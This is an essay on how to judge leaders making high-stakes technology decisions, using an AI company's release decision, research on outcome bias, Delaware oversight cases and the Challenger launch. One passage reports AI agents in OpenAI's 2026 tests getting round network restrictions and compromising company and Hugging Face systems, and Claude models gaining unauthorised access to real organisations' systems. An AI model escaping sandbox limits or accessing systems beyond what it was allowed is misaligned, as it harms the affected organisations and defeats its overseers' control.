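# Good, Bad and Perfect Leadership in High-Stakes Technology Decisions

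## What a standard for leaders has to do, and why perfection is the wrong one

The ethics of leadership concerns what people with power owe to those they have power over, and how to judge whether they have met that obligation. It is an old subject in politics, and it now extends to the heads of companies that build artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, because a few executives make choices that can put very many people in danger. All of these executives make mistakes, as do all heads of government, so a usable standard has to distinguish good leaders from bad ones without requiring perfection.

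The chief executive of an AI company might have to decide whether to release a powerful new system next week, as planned. The system has finished training, but the safety team reports that in some tests it gave real help with a cyberattack on a hospital. The team does not yet know how often this would happen in ordinary use, or whether the planned safeguards would stop it. Another month of work might answer both questions. Investors expect the release, a competitor is about to launch something similar, and many customers would benefit from having the system sooner.

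A high-stakes decision is one that could cause severe or irreversible harm to many people, most of whom did not make the decision. A solo climber's decision to climb doesn't qualify, because the climber mainly risks their own life, and neither does a shop manager's pricing mistake, because it affects other people only slightly.

Under a perfect standard, any mistake, mixed motive or bad result is a failure. A perfect chief executive would choose correctly, without a thought for the share price, and nothing would go wrong afterwards. The other grades depend on a minimum for each criterion of judgement, and strengths elsewhere do not make up for falling below it. An acceptable leader meets every minimum but does little better. In the example, this chief executive reads the report, asks what the extra month would achieve, gives the board a truthful summary and decides for defensible reasons.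 A good leader meets every minimum and does clearly better on most criteria, even with mistakes counted. For example, they might bring in outside testers or decide in advance which results would stop the release. A good leader may still make the wrong decision, and may enjoy the thought of beating a competitor. A bad leader falls seriously or repeatedly below at least one minimum, for instance by telling the board that the tests were clean. Someone who falls below a minimum once, and only slightly, fits none of these grades and should be corrected and watched more closely before anyone judges them.

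### Why a perfect standard fails

Nobody meets a standard of perfection, so it can't be used to tell leaders apart. Suppose two executives each make a hundred important, independent decisions, and one has a 98 per cent chance of getting each decision right while the other has a 90 per cent chance. The chance of a spotless record is about 13 per cent (0.98 to the power of 100) for the first executive and about 3 in 100,000 for the second. Both will very probably fail the standard, although the second makes five times as many mistakes on average. The easiest way to meet the standard is to make very few decisions, which is not what people want from the leader who receives the safety team's report.

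Workplace surveys show that most employees have had a bad boss if any lapse counts, so much depends on where the line is drawn. *Destructive leadership*, by Breevaart, Schyns and Neves, collects studies that asked employees about harmful behaviour by their leaders. Of 2,539 Norwegian employees, 83.7 per cent reported some type of it in the previous six months, and 33.5 per cent reported it quite often or very often. Among 1,132 Swedish employees, the figures were 90.2 per cent for any type and 36.4 per cent for frequent exposure. These figures do not give the share of leaders who are bad, because they rely on employees' reports and the categories are broad enough to include a manager who is merely unclear.

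A perfect standard also gives leaders a reason to hide their mistakes. Breevaart and colleagues cite research by Amy Edmondson, who found that high-performing teams reported more errors than low-performing ones because they felt safer admitting them, not because they made more. Ranking the teams by reported errors would have put them in the wrong order. *The Destructive Loop* (Fors Brandebo and van Baalen, 2026), a study of the Swedish Armed Forces, draws on earlier research to describe how people who fear punishment come to fear mistakes, and then avoid risks and keep quiet. None of this research took place in an AI company, but the same incentive exists wherever the person being judged controls the record. If every known flaw counts as a failure, the chief executive is better off when the safety team doesn't record the flaws it finds.

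A standard of perfection helps the worst leaders most. If the only grades are perfect and imperfect, an executive who concealed the warning can correctly claim to be no worse than competitors who also release systems with known flaws. In *Distinguishing Destructive/Toxic from Incompetent Leadership*, Ducheyne and De Fruyt (2026) describe the harm done by expecting too much of leaders and by tolerating too much from them. When followers expect too much, leaders almost inevitably seem to fail, and organisations that confuse clumsiness with abuse may put people off leading at all. When organisations tolerate abuse because the results are good, they make harm normal. Ducheyne and De Fruyt propose distinguishing leaders by trustworthiness "rather than flawlessness". Their paper interprets existing research without testing it further, and Ducheyne runs a consultancy that develops and assesses leaders.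 The Takshashila Institution's *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward* makes a complaint closer to the AI industry, that constant demands for perfection slow real progress.

The fact that nobody is perfect does not excuse everything a leader does. That every leader falls short of perfection does not show that every leader falls short of a lower standard, or that the size of the shortfall is unimportant. A surgeon who loses a patient to a rare complication and a surgeon who operates drunk are both imperfect. "Nobody is perfect" is a defence only against a critic who demands perfection.

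### Setting a level instead

In the 1950s, the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that people seldom have the time or knowledge to find the best option. Instead, they decide what would satisfy them, examine options as they turn up, and accept one that meets that standard. Simon called this satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might settle on a price and take the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to find out what the highest offer would be.

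Simon was explaining how people choose, so the idea needs some adjustment before it can be used to judge leaders. In Simon's account, people lower their minimum when few options meet it. That is sensible for someone selling a house, but dangerous when judging leaders, because if every company head in an industry dismissed safety warnings, doing so would soon become acceptable. The minimum therefore has to depend on what the people exposed to the harm stand to lose, not on what the available leaders do, which means every leader in an industry could fail. Satisficing also looks only for an option that is good enough, but boards and voters often have to choose between several leaders who all meet the minimum, so the standard needs separate grades for acceptable and good.

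Apart from the practical objections to demanding perfection of leaders, there is a case against moral perfection as an ideal. The philosopher Susan Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, rejected it even for private life. Wolf defines a moral saint as "a person whose every action is as morally good as possible". Whether such saints found their happiness in the happiness of others or sacrificed it out of duty, Wolf argues, their moral virtues would crowd out much that people rightly admire. Someone who spends every hour raising money for the hungry has no time to learn the oboe, and someone who must always look for the best in people cannot easily keep a sarcastic wit. Because these other qualities are good, there are reasons to want people to have them, and therefore reasons not to want everyone to be a saint. Wolf concludes that sainthood should not be "a standard against which any other ideal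 must be judged or justified". Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, diagnosed the problem differently but agreed that a life lived wholly under the priority of morality looks "dismally grey".

The moral saint in Wolf's essay, which is not about executives, would be very reluctant to judge other people negatively. A chief executive with that trait would be slow to suspect that a trusted colleague had cut corners on the tests.

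Under this argument, leaders still have the full duties of their office. Wolf thinks moral evaluation rightly focuses on what a person controls and what is likely to affect other people considerably, and a decision to release a dangerous system is both. Wolf also sets no upper limit on moral goodness. In Wolf's view, Jane Austen is as reasonable a model as Mother Teresa, but it is absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better. A good leader may be vain, ambitious and absorbed in matters that help nobody, but must not treat other people's safety as one more personal interest to weigh against the rest.

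### Ineffective leaders and unethical ones

People call leaders bad for being ineffective or for being unethical, and Barbara Kellerman, a leadership scholar at Harvard, built the 2004 book *Bad Leadership* on this distinction. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Kellerman describes, decries ‘bad leadership’* (2004), Kellerman holds that bad leadership can also be both, and divides it into seven types: incompetent, rigid, intemperate, callous, corrupt, insular and evil. Redcliffe College's review, *Bad Leadership by Barbara Kellerman*, defines an ineffective leader as one who "fails to produce the desired change" and includes breaches of common codes of decency in unethical conduct.

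A leader can have one of the two faults without the other. Kellerman's extreme example is Hitler, who had evil aims and pursued them with striking success between 1933 and 1941. Effectiveness makes such a leader worse. Similarly, a chief executive who suppresses safety reports is more dangerous if they are also very good at getting products out on time.

Kellerman's account is weaker on what makes conduct unethical. *Bad to worse*, Dialogue Review's review of a later Kellerman book, finds little dispute over how to identify an ineffective leader but no universal definition of a morally reprehensible one. Kellerman (2024) largely concedes this in *Harvard expert who wrote books on ‘bad leadership’ has a 12-step program*, an extract from that book. The extract tells readers to distinguish unethical leadership from ineffective leadership, and accepts that what counts as bad leadership in one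 culture or circumstance may not in another.

Organisational psychologists have tried to be more exact. Ståle Einarsen, Merethe Schanke Aasland and Anders Skogstad proposed the most widely used definition of destructive leadership in 2007, and Fors Brandebo and van Baalen adopt it. They define it as "systematic and repeated behaviour" by a leader that violates the organisation's legitimate interest by undermining either its goals, tasks, resources and effectiveness or the motivation, well-being or job satisfaction of subordinates. The definition is based on consequences, so a leader can meet it without bad intentions.

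Einarsen and colleagues then sort destructive leaders by whom they harm. A tyrannical leader serves the organisation's goals while mistreating staff, a supportive-disloyal leader looks after staff at the organisation's expense, and a derailed leader harms both. They place laissez-faire leaders, who hold the post without doing the job, in the middle of the scheme. The chief executive who lets the release date arrive without ruling on the safety warning is a leader of this kind. Fors Brandebo and van Baalen doubt that placement because some research suggests that passive leaders do more harm than active ones. Laissez-faire leadership is also common. In the Norwegian survey, 21.2 per cent of employees reported it as frequent, while only 3.4 per cent reported frequent tyranny.

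Researchers still disagree over how much the leader's will should matter. *Current Approaches, Typologies and Predictors of Deviant Work Behaviors*, a survey of research reviews, quotes a competing definition from 2013 that covers only "volitional behavior", though the leader need not intend the harm. It would cover a leader who chose to override a warning, but might not cover one who never noticed it. It also applies "regardless of justifications", so citing a good cause does not exempt a leader. Lundmark, Stenling, von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Appetite for Destruction*, note that the 2007 definition has been repeatedly criticised for including leaders who harm the organisation but treat their staff well.

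The 2007 definition has a more serious gap for high-stakes decisions. It covers harm to the organisation and its subordinates, but most of the people a dangerous AI system could hurt are outside the organisation. An executive with a devoted staff and record profits could put millions of outsiders at risk and still count as a constructive leader. The word "legitimate" partly fixes this, because a company has no legitimate interest in profiting from a danger it conceals, but someone must still decide which interests are legitimate. The requirement that the behaviour be repeated is also a problem. It sensibly protects a manager who has one bad day, but a single release can do irreversible harm. A bad leader is therefore one who falls below a minimum either seriously or repeatedly.

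Ducheyne and De Fruyt usefully explain why incompetence and toxicity in a leader feel so different to staff. In the research they rely on, trustworthiness has three parts: competence, benevolence and integrity. Incompetent leaders often mean well, and their staff can help them improve. Toxic leaders may be talented and charming, but they lack benevolence and integrity, and their staff are too frightened to tell them anything. Ducheyne and De Fruyt expect people to prefer working for the incompetent leader. That preference is plausible for an office, but much less reassuring when the leader is deciding whether to release a system that might help to shut down hospitals. A kind executive who cannot understand the safety report may do as much damage as a cynical one who can, so a standard for high-stakes decisions needs a separate minimum for competence.

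### What a verdict is for

People who call a leader bad may want to blame the leader, deny them more power, remove them from office or regulate the whole industry. The harm from a mistaken judgment depends on which of these they want to do, so evidence that is enough for one may be too little for another.

A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that a leader is bad. Let *W* be the cost of acting against a leader who is not bad, and *M* the cost of failing to act against one who is. Acting has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as

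*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Public blame can destroy an innocent person's reputation, while holding back usually does little harm, at least for a time. If *W* is nine times *M*, the critic should be more than 90 per cent sure. The formula also leaves out fairness. People have a claim not to be condemned for something they did not do, even if blaming them would do less harm than holding back. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt partly for this reason.

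Deciding whether to trust a leader with more power works the other way round. No executive has a right to control a larger and more dangerous system, and withholding that control from a deserving person usually does only modest harm. If wrongly granting power would do four times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, refusing is the better choice once the chance that the leader is bad exceeds 20 per cent. A board could reasonably decline to widen a chief executive's authority on evidence too weak to justify public criticism.

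Removal usually falls somewhere between the two. Dismissal disrupts a company and may bring in someone worse, but a board that waits for certainty leaves the leader able to do harm. Kellerman claims, without evidence in the extract, that leaders who go bad "nearly never self-correct", which, if true, would favour acting early. The right response also depends on the kind of fault. Ducheyne and De Fruyt recommend starting with feedback, training and supervision for incompetence. For toxic conduct, they recommend independent investigation and protection for followers, and removal if the conduct persists. A board can also take a particular decision away from a leader while it investigates, which requires less proof than dismissal.

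Lawmakers may not need to judge any individual leader in order to regulate. To require outside testing before release, they have to show that releasing without it is dangerous and that the rule would reduce the danger without imposing too great a burden. They can show this even if every current chief executive is good, because the rule will also bind their successors. Proof that one executive lied is not by itself an argument for a law that covers everyone.

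When someone publicly labels a leader, listeners may mistake a judgement made for one of these purposes for a judgement made for another. In the autumn of 2004, journalists asked Kellerman about the American presidential candidates. The Harvard Gazette reported that Kellerman declined to call either man's leadership bad because doing so would have made the work look partisan.

### Power held on behalf of others

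The idea of a fiduciary is a better source of criteria for the grades than a list of traits that people dislike in their bosses. A fiduciary holds power on behalf of others and owes them care, loyalty and an honest account. The standard example is a trustee who manages money for a child. The child cannot supervise the trustee or judge the investments, and bears any losses. Even so, the law does not require the best possible return. A trustee who invests prudently and loses money in a crash has done nothing wrong, but secretly borrowing from the fund is wrong even if the fund grows.

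Each of the trustee's duties corresponds to a criterion for judging the release decision. Care means giving the decision the attention its dangers call for, which includes reading the warning, understanding it and finding out what more testing would reveal. The matching criterion is the quality of the decision, as distinct from its result. Loyalty means using power for the people it is supposed to serve and not for personal gain or glory, so the second criterion is motive. The duty to give an honest account becomes a criterion of honesty about the unresolved warning in what the chief executive tells the board, the regulator and the public. Finally, a trustee answers to a court that can order repayment or appoint someone else, so the last criterion is accountability. It matters even when the leader is good, for the same reason that Karl Popper asked how to stop bad rulers from doing too much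 damage.

One objection to the trustee analogy is that company directors generally owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and the people an AI system might harm never entrusted its maker with anything. A trustee, by contrast, knowingly accepts the role, and the law names the beneficiary. Kellerman raises the same difficulty from the public's side in *She Marches to the Beat of Her Own Drummer*, asking how ordinary people are supposed to weigh in on what AI companies decide. Some companies have said they accept a wider duty; OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". But the standard cannot depend on such declarations, because a company could then escape it by not making one.

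A moral case for the wider duty can rest on two features of a trustee's position. A trustee has discretion over something that matters greatly to other people, and those people can neither watch the decisions closely nor protect themselves from them. Both are true of the release decision, with or without a contract. The case supports a limited duty. An executive must take care not to gamble with other people's safety and must be honest with them about the risk, but does not have to run the company for everyone's benefit the way a trustee runs a fund for a child.

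This extension adds two more criteria. The first is the interests of the people affected. A duty of loyalty means little until it is clear whose interests count and what happens when investors, customers and bystanders want different things. The second is necessity, or whether there was a serious reason to break a duty. A trustee who takes money from one child's fund to save another child's life has broken a duty for such a reason, and a chief executive who releases the system early because a more reckless competitor would otherwise do so first claims a similar reason.

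## Judging a decision by what could be known when it was made

The first criterion for judging a leader is the quality of the decision, and the result is a poor guide to that quality. Suppose the chief executive with the worrying safety report takes the extra month, corrects the fault and brings in outside testers, who find nothing more. After the release, an attacker shuts down a hospital by a method nobody had thought of. A competitor ignores a similar report and releases on schedule, and no harm follows because no attacker happens to try. The first executive made the better decision even though the result was worse.

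Any decision under uncertainty is a bet. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote that judging a bet "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". A fair critic works out the odds from what the leader could have learned with reasonable care in the time available, even if the leader didn't learn it. Otherwise an executive could escape blame by not reading a safety report. The critic leaves out anything that nobody could have learned until later.

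### What an outcome can reveal

Outcomes are still some evidence of how good a decision was, because outsiders seldom know what a leader knew. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident can reasonably suspect a bad decision. They think outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to misrepresent what they knew, as executives facing lawsuits often do.

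The underlying reason, the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin writes in *Hindsight Evidence*, is that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. She discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 case about a police officer who shot and killed a driver who was reaching into his coat. The driver had no weapon. Most of the appeal judges held that this was irrelevant because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters replied that it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. They wanted to use the outcome to work out what the officer had seen, not to blame the officer for failing to predict the future.

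An invented example shows how much an outcome can reveal. Suppose a careful leader's gambles end in disaster 1 per cent of the time and a careless leader's 5 per cent. A critic starts out undecided, with an even chance that a particular leader is careless. After one disaster, the probability that this leader is careless is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83 per cent.

Safe outcomes shift the probability much less. A careless leader gets through ten gambles without a disaster about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10), and a careful one about 90 per cent (0.99 to the power of 10). After ten safe outcomes, the probability of carelessness is

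0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 40 per cent.

The critic would need 72 safe outcomes in a row to bring the probability below 5 per cent. If disasters were ten times rarer for both kinds of leader, ten safe outcomes would leave it at 49 per cent, almost where it started. A dozen risky releases without a catastrophe are therefore very little evidence of how carefully an AI company's leaders decide. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a critic can often learn more from them.

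The 83 per cent figure depends on how common careless leaders are to begin with. If only one leader in ten is careless, a disaster raises the probability that this leader is careless to about 36 per cent. That would be enough to refuse the leader more power if the threshold for doing so is 20 per cent, but it would fall far short of a 90 per cent threshold for public blame. The calculation also assumes that careful and careless leaders face equally dangerous choices. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI companies, warns that judging by results produces "the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick".

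### How people misuse outcomes

Outcome bias means judging the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably reduced the effect. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

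The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something more about the patient. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 people to judge choices about simple gambles, and told them that a fair roulette wheel decided the results and that the person choosing had no extra information. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result also affected the ratings when he didn't take it. When he chose the certain $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

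Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, having published their study plan beforehand. Each person saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the original students, most participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 leaned the other way, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Many people may therefore be applying a principle they believe in rather than making a mistake they would regret. The principle is wrong when the odds are known, but reminding people to be fair is unlikely to change their minds.

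A related error, hindsight bias, makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested its effect on judgments of negligence with 76 Stanford students. Some heard a planning hearing about whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter. The others heard the same evidence at a mock trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had come. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. American negligence law often makes the same comparison, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost, *B*, was less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm times its size.

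At the hearing, 24 per cent of the students wanted the city to hire the operator, while at the trial 57 per cent thought it should have done so. Kamin and Rachlinski had a judge warn some of the mock jurors about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but 56 per cent of that group still found the city liable. The experiment can't establish which students judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, in which case learning of the flood would have corrected an error. This matters for AI, where a leader may be wrong to rate an unprecedented risk as low.

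Professional experience does not remove the problem. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) asked European insolvency specialists to judge a chief executive's plan to rescue a failing company. Most of the specialists investigate or rule on directors' liability. On an 11-point scale where higher is worse, the plan scored 4.83 among those who did not know what happened next and 6.19 among those who learned that the company went bankrupt. The second group judged the plan more harshly even though the two groups' estimates of the risk of bankruptcy were close, at 48 and 52 per cent.

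The timing of a warning about hindsight bias may matter. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* cites 2022 research by Conklin, which found that a prompt given to jurors before the evidence significantly reduced the bias. A board can do better by assessing a chief executive's major decisions before the results arrive.

When boards set pay, they often reward chief executives for luck. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) studied the largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. No American chief executive controlled the price of crude oil, which fell sharply at the end of 1985 after Saudi Arabia decided to produce more. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore use the price to isolate the effect of luck on a company's performance. A 1 per cent rise in shareholders' wealth generally raised the chief executive's pay by about 0.38 per cent, and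 a 1 per cent rise caused by the oil price raised it by 0.35 per cent. Pay rose whenever the oil price rose, but in five of the years studied it also rose when the price fell.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also looked at a wider group of companies and found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by between 23 and 33 per cent. This counts against the innocent explanation that companies in a booming industry pay executives more because they could earn more elsewhere. If rewarding luck served shareholders, closely supervised companies should do it at least as much as others. A chief executive who takes a reckless risk and gets away with it can expect a bonus, much as a government may win votes because a disaster did not happen.

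### What courts ask of directors

American courts partly guard against hindsight through the business judgment rule. Under this rule, they generally defer to directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision and acted in good faith, even if the company lost a lot of money. Strohmaier and colleagues quote the courts' reasoning that "after the fact litigation is a most imperfect device". The rule also encourages directors to take sensible risks, which shareholders usually want.

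Courts have less reason to defer to directors who never looked into a danger. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring serious risks and must respond to the warnings it produces. Shareholders rarely win claims that directors failed in this duty. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

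In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. As Mondaq summarises the allegations, inspections had found increasingly serious problems, but there was no record that the board ever discussed them. Managers allegedly chose whether to tell the board anything about food safety, according to a summary on JD Supra. The court held that this arrangement was not enough for a risk so central to the business.

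The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same duty to Boeing's directors in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) reports that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for reporting on aircraft safety and did not respond properly to red flags, including press reports about the crashes. The ruling allowed the claims to proceed without deciding whether they were true. The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

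In principle these cases concern what directors did before a disaster, but they usually reach court only after one. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of such rulings, each following a "corporate trauma" over product safety. A board that never asks about safety and happens to avoid a crash is unlikely to face a claim.

Critics can also object that the business judgment rule is too lenient when outsiders bear the harm. Shareholders elect the board, share in the profits from successful risks, can spread their money across many companies, and lose at most what they invested. None of this applies to the patients of a hospital that an attacker shuts down using AI. A release might have a 90 per cent chance of earning the company $1 billion and a 10 per cent chance of costing it $2 billion and causing $20 billion of harm to other people. On average, the company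 would gain $700 million and outsiders would lose $2 billion. A well-informed board with no personal stake could approve the release, and the rule would protect it if shareholders sued.

Outsiders can sue the company and regulators can fine it, but this helps only if the company can pay for the harm and money can repair it. Hindsight bias can also lead courts to punish reasonable decisions, which Kamin and Rachlinski expect to push companies into spending more on precautions than the risks justify. That is a reason to be cautious about judging results, but it doesn't justify accepting a low level of care. In a high-stakes decision, a leader should take more care the more harm outsiders could suffer, and should have to show that they took it. A leader can therefore satisfy the business judgment rule and still fall below the moral minimum.

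### What a careful decision contains

Careful decisions require competence at the task, which is different from general trustworthiness. An honest and capable team that runs a website can sensibly release features quickly and fix whatever breaks, because a broken page does little harm. To handle a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, the same people would need to study near misses, rehearse emergencies and sometimes let the most knowledgeable person overrule a superior. Ducheyne and De Fruyt count competence as part of trustworthiness, but skill at raising money or designing popular products is not evidence of skill at controlling dangerous ones. A chief executive must understand the safety tests well enough to recognise a weak answer about them, but need not be able to run them.

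A careful leader also looks for evidence against the decision they favor. They might ask a capable team to argue against the release, or decide before testing which results would stop it. A leader who only asks whether there is any reason to delay will hear mostly from people who want to launch.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a missed warning fairly. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a report by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established, write that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions. The agents compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In hindsight, the May traffic looks alarming. A fair critic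 would ask how often similar traffic turns out to be harmless, what the engineers did to trace it, and what would have been lost by pausing the tests.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic deserves some credit for the search, although OpenAI's disclosure prompted it.

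When someone raises a serious warning, the leader should answer it in writing before acting. A written answer records what the leader believed at the time, and nobody can quietly change it once the result is known. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge a decision that ends badly by whether the leader disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning and did not retaliate against the critic. Under their proposal, a leader who decided reasonably can use the record as a defence. Executives could learn to write polite answers that change nothing, so reviewers must also judge whether the answer was a good one.

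People need to feel safe to give warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker could pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody could punish them for it. A safety team needs similar protection.

A careful leader keeps decisions reversible where possible. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can release it to a few customers first and switch it off if something goes wrong, but one that publishes the system for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. If a decision cannot be reversed, the leader has to do all the checking beforehand and needs much stronger evidence that it is safe.

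### How strong the evidence should be

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI systems more capable than people, and resigned after losing confidence in the company's leadership. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a human can.) Saunders ranks the possible evidence for safety from best to worst:

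1. A mathematical proof that the risks are impossible, which Saunders thinks nobody can provide for AI.
2. A solid theory that gives precise estimates of the risk, as physicists have for nuclear reactions.
3. A "safety case", or argument that dangerous behaviour cannot happen, that scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that reveal a danger, which the developers understand and fix in a way that prevents all similar problems.
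6. Tests that reveal a danger, which the developers patch without preventing similar ones.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers find serious holes.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes", or impressions from limited use.

Suppose the chief executive has engineers block only the hospital attack that the safety team found, then releases the system on schedule. The evidence would be at level 6, which Saunders considers unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand a fault cannot know how many similar ones remain. The extra month might raise the evidence to level 5. Saunders ranks an argument that nobody has reviewed (level 8) below one with serious holes (level 7). That order is debatable, since the unreviewed argument might be sound, but it makes sense if most unreviewed arguments have serious holes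 too.

Saunders doubts that anyone will be able to show that the risk from advanced AI is acceptably low in itself, and so would also weigh it against the benefits. The analysis should include harms to the rest of society, examine the risks and benefits with equal rigour, and go to independent reviewers. Saunders argues that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe find it difficult to think critically about how it could go wrong. The benefits should exceed the harms by a wide margin. A ratio of 1.1 to 1 is not enough, but "maybe 10x" could be, if the analysts are confident that their estimates are not wrong by a factor of ten.

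Saunders suggests the tenfold margin without deriving it, but it would cover moderate errors in both estimates. If a company has overestimated the benefits threefold and underestimated the risks threefold, an apparent benefit-to-risk ratio of 10 to 1 is really about 1.1 to 1, so the benefits still slightly outweigh the risks. The margin would not cover the much larger errors that are possible when nobody has seen the kind of disaster in question. For the worst outcomes, Saunders also considers the risk alone, and thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending human life would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test.

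Saunders worries more about the harm from acting than the harm from waiting, because some failures are permanent. Waiting can also cause permanent harm, for example to patients who would have benefited from a medical discovery. The preference for waiting is strongest when a short delay would produce better evidence, as in the release example. Some executives will answer that a rival will not wait, a claim Saunders addresses with separate principles.

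Saunders also testifies about how OpenAI drafted a framework for rating the dangers of its systems. The top rating, "Critical", covered systems that could threaten humanity as a whole. According to Saunders, the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release such a system, and a senior executive asked whether it might sometimes want to. Saunders and others argued for a commitment not to release systems rated "High" or "Critical" unless the company could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made that commitment, and Saunders credits it for this but objects that the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

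The executive's question has some merit, because a dangerous system might also prevent other dangers, and Saunders's own weighing of benefits against harms allows for that. But a company that doesn't answer the question in advance will answer it under pressure to launch, when its judgement is likely to be worst.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. During a break in the discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of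 engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection, and the shuttle launched at about 36°F (2°C).

The decision to launch Challenger was a poor one, judged by what people knew or could easily have found out the night before. The engineers who objected understood the joint well, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure could cost lives. The search for evidence was much weaker, because the participants looked mainly at flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage, where temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the earlier flights, as the participants could have done before the launch. The rings had shown damage on all four of the coldest flights, but on only three of the other twenty.

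The decision to launch would have been bad even if the O-rings had held. Thiokol did put its reasons in writing. It conceded that cold rings would take longer to seal, but called the temperature data inconclusive and relied on a backup ring. The engineers were free to object, but four managers made the final decision without them, and nobody told the NASA officials who gave the final approval that Thiokol had at first advised against launching. Like the directors of Blue Bell, those officials depended on managers who could choose what to pass on. The launch could not be reversed after ignition, while waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm by comparison.

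The danger was harder to see because all 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, there was a 79 per cent chance that all 24 flights would return safely, so the record gave little reason to prefer the managers' figure. The two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, and Saunders's tenfold margin would offer little protection against an error of that size.

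*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines why experienced people made this decision. Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. When O-rings came back damaged from an early flight, engineers studied the damage, concluded that there was enough margin for safety and accepted the risk. They came to expect such damage on later flights, and when it was worse than expected, they repeated the analysis and accepted a little more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Pressure over schedules and budgets was routine, so it did not feel like a reason to break any rule.

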